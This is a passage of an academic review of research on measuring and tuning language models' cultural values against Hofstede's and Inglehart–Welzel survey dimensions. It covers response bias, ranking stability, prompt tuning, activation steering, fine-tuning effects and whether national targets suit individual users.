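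Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a combination of a trait, which pushes the two kinds of answers in opposite directions, and a response bias, which pushes them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of answers, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 for the models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounts for 84% of the differences between models and 9% of those between people.

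This bias can make a poor scale look reliable. The models' answers produced a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed statements, but around zero or below on scales where half the statements were reversed. The bias is smaller in more capable models. In the ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4, it was about half as large as in the open-weight ones, but still more than twice the average person's.

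The VSM has some protection against this problem, because the subtractions in its formulas cancel out a habit of choosing high numbers. But if a model gave the same answer to all 24 questions, whether 1, 3 or 5, it would score *C* on every dimension. The researcher's choice of constants would then determine which country the model resembled.

The protection also fails when the scales run in different directions. On question 20, 5 means "always", while on question 23, 1 means "strongly agree". If a model's answers shifted half a point toward "always" and half a point toward "strongly agree", its power distance score would rise by 25(0.5 + 0.5) = 25 points, without any preference for hierarchy.

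Respondents to the Rokeach Value Survey rank 18 values against each other, so they can't rate them all as most important. A model could still favor values near the top of an alphabetical list, so researchers would have to shuffle the order.

### Are rankings of models more stable?

Didenko and colleagues make the best case for comparing models with one another. In each of their scenarios, a model chooses between two acceptable actions, one more emancipative or secular and the other more obedient or religious. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the emancipative or secular action. They ranked the models separately under different conditions, and the table shows the average correlation between those rankings.

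| What changed | Obedient–emancipative axis | Sacred–secular axis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (11 models) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| English or Russian (11 models) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Role: adviser, agent, choosing for someone or judging others (20 models) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic, such as family or work (20 models) | 0.59 | 0.41 |

All of these correlations are higher than unrelated rankings would usually produce. The lower ones are partly due to the design, because each role and topic has its own scenarios. Even if topic had no effect on the models' relative positions, differences between scenarios would limit the correlation to about 0.69 on the first axis and 0.44 on the second. The corresponding limits for role are 0.80 and 0.56, so the model's role does change the ranking, especially on the sacred–secular axis.

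The ranking was most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20 between roles. For example, gpt-oss-120b ranked 4th on the secular axis in one role and 18th in another.

The scores changed more than the rankings did. On average, the models made emancipative or secular choices 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behavior. Such a shift may leave the order of the models almost unchanged, but it changes which country a model appears to resemble. Didenko and colleagues do not place their models on a map of countries, because the models' scores and the countries' scores have different units.

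A ranking could also be stable because models consistently favor one answer position. Didenko and colleagues could automatically determine the order of the options in 141 scenarios, and the emancipative or secular action came second in 129 of them. They did not vary the order in the main test, so a model with a slight preference for second options would look more emancipative in both languages and at every temperature. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but its details no longer exist. Swapping the options would settle the question, and they plan to do this for some of the models.

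### Do the answers predict behavior?

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared several ways of measuring a model's values. They gave 35 versions of open-weight models a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten types of values, along with 5,144 situations such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over AI policy. For each situation, the models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs, and wrote their own advice.

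Among the 14 versions with enough data, the ranking of values in the questionnaire had almost no relation to the ranking in the written advice (a rank correlation of 0.04). So a model that endorses independence in a questionnaire may not emphasize it when giving advice.

Chetvergov and colleagues stress that the result is only descriptive, because the questionnaire and the situations cover different subjects. Advice about a divorce will tend to mention safety whatever the adviser's values are. Software also identified the values expressed in each piece of advice, and the main program found none in almost half the cases. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 200. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the scoring.

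Ratings and choices about the same situations agreed much better. Of the 17 versions with usable data, 10 passed all the tests for a link between the two. Among those 10, a typical version chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models therefore have some consistent preferences between particular actions, which are easier to show than a general commitment to a value.

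People's questionnaire answers are also weak predictors of their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans the same 40-item questionnaire, then asked them to choose between actions in situations taken from Reddit posts. Each action represented one of Schwartz's ten types of values. The values in the questionnaire and in the choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, neither correlation is statistically significant, and the difference between them means little.

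However, the ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while their questionnaire answers differed more. If models behave alike, differences between their questionnaire scores can't predict differences in their behavior. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with those of the human participants. Perhaps some actions were better advice, and sensible respondents chose them whatever their values. Every situation was a multiple-choice question, so Huang and colleagues didn't observe what models do when they act on their own.

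*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) correlated the values models expressed with their ratings of specific actions, such as taking in elderly in-laws or finding them an assisted living facility. Didenko and colleagues report that the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3, and that some were negative or not significant. They also cite work by Kovač and colleagues, in which models' stated values correlated at less than 0.3 with their behavior in a donation task.

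None of this evidence on behavior comes from the VSM. A direct test would be to give the questionnaire to many models and check whether those with higher power distance scores are, for example, less likely to question a manager's bad instruction while carrying out a task.

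## What happens when the dimensions become a target for a model's behaviour?

Developers can bring a language model's questionnaire answers much closer to a country's published scores, but the model's other behaviour improves less reliably. In one experiment, the settings that gave the best match on Hofstede's questionnaire also produced by far the worst-rated answers. Training a model toward one end of a dimension can also make it worse at expressing the other end when a user asks. Even if the match were perfect, a national average might not be the right target for an assistant.

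A score becomes a target when developers adjust a model until its answers produce that score. The simplest method is cultural prompting, a written instruction that moves the model's scores only part of the way to the target. Prompt tuning replaces the written instruction with numbers that a search procedure has found to work better. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it processes a text, without changing the weights.

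### Tuning a prompt toward Hofstede's scores

The most direct attempt is *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025). A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such lists that need not correspond to real words. Masoud and colleagues put ten of these lists before an ordinary instruction and each VSM question, and searched for the numbers that gave the lowest error. The error is the average difference between the model's scores and the country's on the six dimensions, which is Luther and Brown's total distance divided by six.

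Most training methods need to know how good each answer is. No single VSM answer is right or wrong, though, and the error exists only once the model has answered all 24 questions. Masoud and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a form of trial and error:

1. Start with seven candidate prompts, made from words such as "culture", "individualistic" and "collectivistic".
2. Give the model the questionnaire with each candidate and calculate the error.
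3. For each candidate $x$, create a variant $v = x + \beta(x_{\text{best}} - x + b - c)$, where $x_{\text{best}}$ is the candidate with the lowest error, $b$ and $c$ are two others picked at random, and $\beta$ is 0.9.
4. Replace about 90% of the candidate's numbers with the variant's, and keep the result only if its error is lower.
5. Repeat for up to 50 rounds.

Masoud and colleagues ran the search for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India on four small open-weight models. Each search took about a day on one GPU on average. The best result was with Llama 3.1 8B for the United States, where the error fell from 22 to 3 points per dimension. The table compares the tuned prompts with simply telling the model to answer as someone from the country. It omits two sets of figures for Llama 3.1 8B and India because they repeat the figures for China, probably through a copying error.

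| Measure | Part of the objective? | Result with the tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Error on Hofstede's dimensions | Yes | Better in 14 of 15 cases |
| Error on four World Values Survey scores | No | Better in 13 of 16 |
| Order of the four countries on those scores | No | Better for 3 of 4 models, unchanged for the other |
| Quiz on cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | No | Better in 7 of 15, worse in 6 |
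| Which answer three GPT models found more culturally appropriate | No | Preferred in 13 of 16 |

So the gains extended beyond the questionnaire, but there are reasons to discount them. On the World Values Survey scores, two plain sentences about the country's culture did better than the tuned prompt in 9 of 16 cases. One statement about Saudi Arabia was that people often make decisions with the family's interest in mind. The judges were all OpenAI models, so the preference for the tuned answers may reflect what those models learned to associate with a country. No one from the four countries rated the answers.

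Part of Mistral 7B's improvement may come from giving usable answers at all. Masoud and colleagues counted any answer they couldn't match to an option as neutral. With only the country instruction, Mistral's error was 18.0 for the United States, 26.2 for China and 11.6 for India. A respondent scoring exactly 50 on every dimension would have errors of 18.2, 26.5 and 11.7, so Mistral's original answers were probably almost all neutral or unreadable. This would also explain why Mistral for India was the one case that got worse, since neutral answers already come close to India's middling scores.

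### A better score without better answers

Masoud and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of search settings with China as the target. The seventh combination had the lowest error on Hofstede's dimensions (12.5), but the GPT judges gave it 10 points out of 100, while the other 14 got between 62 and 80. A developer who chose the prompt with the best questionnaire score would therefore have picked the one the judges rated worst for conversation. Among the other 14, combinations with lower error tended to get slightly better ratings (*r* = −0.27, calculated from the published figures), but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

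One reason this can happen is that the objective rewards only the totals. The models answered with whole numbers, and the power distance formula multiplies one difference between answers by 35 and another by 25. The smallest change that raises the score by exactly 5 points lowers the first difference by two steps and raises the second by three (−70 + 75). The model would have to become less hierarchical on half the scale and more hierarchical on the other half. The search would keep this change if it brought the total closer to the target.

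The sample answers in the paper's appendix show the same gap between scores and behaviour. When asked whether it preferred restraint or indulgence, the model with the American prompt chose restraint and the one with the Chinese prompt chose indulgence. Hofstede's published scores for indulgence are 68 for the United States and 24 for China, so both answers contradict the target scores. When asked whether it was individualistic or collectivistic, the model with the Indian prompt picked option 1, and it picked option 1 again after the two options were swapped.

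Other samples are stereotypes. Asked "Who are you?", the model with the Saudi prompt described itself as a devout Muslim from Mecca and a descendant of the Prophet Muhammad. With the Chinese prompt, it said it was a diligent person who always puts family and community first. The ordinary instruction to answer as a citizen of the country may have caused some of this, since the samples don't include answers without the tuned prompt. But in some settings the search itself also began from stereotypes, as the larger sets of starting phrases included "Obedience is a Core Value" and "Follow Duty Without Question".

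Masoud and colleagues acknowledge that tying a model's behaviour to national indices could reinforce stereotypes. They recommend several prompts per country, review by local people, and a way for users to opt out.

### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering usually starts from pairs of texts that differ in the value a developer wants to change. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used everyday dilemmas based on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded the model's activations for each dilemma with a secular answer and with a traditional one, and averaged the differences to get a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ in four of the model's layers:

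$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward secular answers and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it toward traditional ones. In three small models, combining this adjustment with a detailed description of a person from the target country brought the answers closer to the survey results for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone.

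However, Dang and colleagues couldn't move one axis without the other. For every unit of movement along the intended axis, the models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Adding the description lowered this to 0.53 for Llama but left it at about 0.73 for the other two models. Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated among countries, at 0.47. But this means that a country one standard deviation higher on one axis is on average only about half a standard deviation higher on the other. If the two axes have similar spreads, they are more strongly linked in the models than among countries. A developer who made a model less secular for one market would probably also make it less tolerant and less trusting.

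Steering also reduced the models' general ability. On a multilingual knowledge test, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61% to 53% in the worst case, while the other two models lost at most 3.4 percentage points.

Other researchers have steered models in similar ways. In a pilot study, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features that shift a model between individualism and collectivism, but the only evidence is example answers. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares its method with one that uses a separate steering vector for each country, and suggests that one fixed direction is a poor fit for a target with six attributes.

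### What does a national target tell a model about one user?

A national average is a weak guide to an individual's values, as the variance figures for IBM employees showed. If 4.2% of the variance is between countries, assuming that each user's values match the national average instead of the world average reduces the typical error by only 2%. Even if 20% is between countries, the reduction is only 11%.

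Wightman and colleagues studied whose answers models resemble. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored how close each respondent's answers were to each model's, then tested how well country and 15 social traits, such as education, income and religion, predicted those scores.

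For eight of the ten models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation. The other two were Mistral Large, at 7%, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 28%. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 social traits together. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%. The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country the same social makeup, so country is not just a stand-in for education or income.

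The results depended on which questions were used. On the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less than the social traits did for six of the ten models, but much more for Claude Opus 4.6. The full set also covered topics such as trust in institutions, gay rights and European unification. Wightman and colleagues suspect that such questions partly capture a country's politics and media.

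Their results give some support to national targets, since models match people in some countries better than in others. The average match was best in Sweden and worst in Bulgaria. But country and all 15 traits together explain less than half of the variation in the match, and a national target would leave differences within countries in place. Muslim respondents had the lowest average match of any social group, and poorer and less educated people also matched less well. Allowing the effects of these traits to differ by country barely improved the predictions, so the same groups are probably at a disadvantage in most of the countries.

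### What one-sided training does to other views

A national target might do less harm if users could easily override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users can still do this after a model is fine-tuned. They used the two-option questions from CDEval, the benchmark based on Hofstede's dimensions. For each of the six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, giving 12 runs per model. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of the training.

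The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. As intended, all three soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question when the prompt stated no preference. But they also became steadily worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. For instance, a model trained toward collectivism would give the collectivist answer even when it was instructed to put personal choice first.

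Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models could still identify which answer matched the requested view, and found that they mostly couldn't. The models' ability to identify it declined at about the same rate as how often they followed the instruction. Only a small share of failures came from a model that identified the right answer but didn't give it.

Much of the damage was reversible. When Dierking and colleagues trained the final Llama models to identify which answer matched each view, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. However, the two tasks use similar wording, so some of this recovery may come from practice with the format.

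These experiments were harsher than ordinary training because the training signal was usually unanimous and the models trained only on two-option questions. When the models answered in their own words, the decline came later. Prompt tuning avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights and a developer can remove the prompt.

Still, a formula for training with rewards shows why even mild one-sidedness can matter. Suppose every answer expressing one view earns Δ more reward than every answer expressing the other. The best policy under the usual objective then multiplies that view's original odds by at least

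$$e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where β measures how loosely training ties the model to its starting point. (It is unrelated to the β in the prompt search.) Take a model that originally expresses two views equally often, and a gap in reward of exactly 0.1. With β = 10, the favored view appears 73% of the time, and with β = 50 it appears 99.3% of the time. A slight majority among the people who rate answers can create such a gap.

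Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target for how often each view should appear and penalizing the model for departing from it. The resulting mix falls between the target and what rewards alone would produce. If rewards alone would produce a 99 to 1 split, the target is an even split, and the two carry equal weight, the odds become √99 to 1, or about 91 to 9. In two small tests with a Llama model, the method moved the views on one dimension closer to their target while rewards pushed the views on another to one side.

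A national survey could supply such a target, and the model would then express minority views in proportion to how many people hold them instead of omitting them. But matching the survey across all conversations doesn't guarantee that any particular user gets an answer that suits them.

### Asking people to judge actual answers

Developers can also skip the national scores and ask people which answers they prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this with nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or a difficult conversation with one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of these requests, each with four answers. One answer was Llama 3.3 70B's default, and the researchers chose the other three to represent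 the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them.

Hofstede's individualism, views on gender roles and the two Inglehart–Welzel axes served only to make the answers differ, and the answers did not have to match any national score. The main results concern the Inglehart–Welzel axes, which 70% of the requests used.

Participants within each country differed a lot in the answers they chose, but the overall pattern was similar in all five countries. The axes that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the survey covers God, abortion and national pride.

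The researchers also gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the American participants' preferences.

Two features of the study make the differences between people look larger than they are. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the default answer, which American participants had picked 61% of the time and Indian participants 35%. If the requests were split evenly between the two axes, an American's score on each axis rests on only about three choices. With so few choices, someone who chose at random would often score far from the middle. Random choices would also produce a distribution centered on "balanced", which is what the researchers found in every country.

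This still doesn't justify using national scores as a target. Either people in the five countries want similar things from everyday answers, or values hardly affect which answer they choose. Either way, knowing a country's position on the map would help little in writing a wedding toast. The popularity of the default answer did vary by country, so nationality or language made some difference, but the map didn't predict that difference.

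Zhang and colleagues then built the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 separately recruited people from the same five countries. Preference data usually contain answers sampled independently from a model. In their tests, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, so people comparing them would usually have no traditional answer to choose. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. In further experiments, models fine-tuned on these more varied answers learned to favor a given set of values, while those fine-tuned on ordinary samples barely changed.

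### Are survey statistics the wrong test?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) say in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that researchers who compare models with survey results have gone "astray". They argue that what a group regards as its culture usually has little to do with differences in class or education, which such surveys often record. For example, Portuguese people of all education levels love fado music. They also object that the survey approach implies a model can handle at most one culture.

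The second objection is too strong, because researchers can ask one model to answer as people from many countries and score each set of answers separately. The first is better, because two people can share a language, jokes, songs and memories of the same events while disagreeing about authority or religion, and no average of their opinions describes what they share.

As an alternative, Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese students write factual questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions don't mention Portugal, since people rarely name their own country when they talk to a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% of the 327 questions right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. A model fine-tuned for European Portuguese got 40%, compared with 26% for the Llama model it was based on. On a more conventional test that names the country, the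 two models were almost level, at 52% and 50%.

The new test is better at detecting whether a model assumes the right context without being told. But the students were encouraged to choose questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, which partly explains the low scores. More importantly, the test measures knowledge, not values. A model could name Portugal's bridges and finance ministers and still give advice that most Portuguese people would find disrespectful. Masoud and colleagues' results also suggest that knowledge and values are separate, since tuning toward Hofstede's scores often left cultural knowledge unchanged or worse. Branco and colleagues show that surveys miss an important part of culture, but their test doesn't replace surveys as a measure of values.

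### Should a model match national values?

A survey records what people say they value. It doesn't establish that those values are right or that people want an assistant to share them. Someone may value obedience in children and still want blunt advice about a tax form. Dierking and colleagues separate the technical problem of making a system follow certain principles from the normative problem of choosing and justifying them. A Hofstede score can help with the technical problem at most.

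One reason to match local values is respect. Branco and colleagues want models to acknowledge and support what a group considers its own culture. Masoud and colleagues make a practical argument that a model with the same outlook everywhere can give answers that don't fit local expectations. Advice on how to disagree with a manager may backfire in other countries if it is based on American office norms.

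The third argument is about power. If hundreds of millions of people consult models that lean the same way, one set of values could crowd out others. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) warns that common ways of evaluating models can entrench a narrow cultural outlook and marginalize other perspectives. Wightman and colleagues add that the imbalance involves class too, so models may reinforce the values of people who are already privileged. This argument is strong because declining to choose a target leaves the existing default in place, and that default isn't neutral.

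One objection is that national targets could repeat the same problem within each country. Wightman and colleagues warn that a majority profile for a country disregards minority perspectives. A model matched to India's average might suit India better than an American default does, but it would still give hundreds of millions of Indians values they don't hold, now presented as their own.

Another objection is that some widely held norms are unjust. The survival end of the Inglehart–Welzel map includes the view that homosexuality is never justifiable. Wightman and colleagues note that most models either refuse to answer questions about gay rights and gender equality or support equal rights, which may be one reason their answers match those of religious respondents less well. Closing that gap would mean weakening the models' support for equal rights in the places where gay people may need it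 most. Someone who favors local values could reasonably reply that models should adapt only in harmless matters, such as politeness, but national scores are a poor tool for this because a single axis combines attitudes to homosexuality with trust, happiness and willingness to sign a petition.

Johnson argues that evaluation should reveal a model's values, not prescribe them. This is a good rule for researchers who publish scores, and it is a reason not to treat a country's score as the correct answer. But it doesn't help developers choose a model's default values, and every model they release has some.

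Letting users choose avoids much of the conflict. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant suggests recipes with meat by default but stops once it learns that the user is vegan. This doesn't require knowing the national rate of meat-eating. People's stated preferences point in a similar direction. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa about how AI should represent their cultures. They recommend involving communities directly, paying attention to religion and tradition as well as geography, and respecting cultural "redlines".

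User choice has limits too. Many people never state their values or change a setting, so the default still matters. Some choices affect other people, as when a manager asks for help keeping women out of senior jobs. Neither the user's consent nor the average opinion in the user's country is enough to decide whether the model should help.
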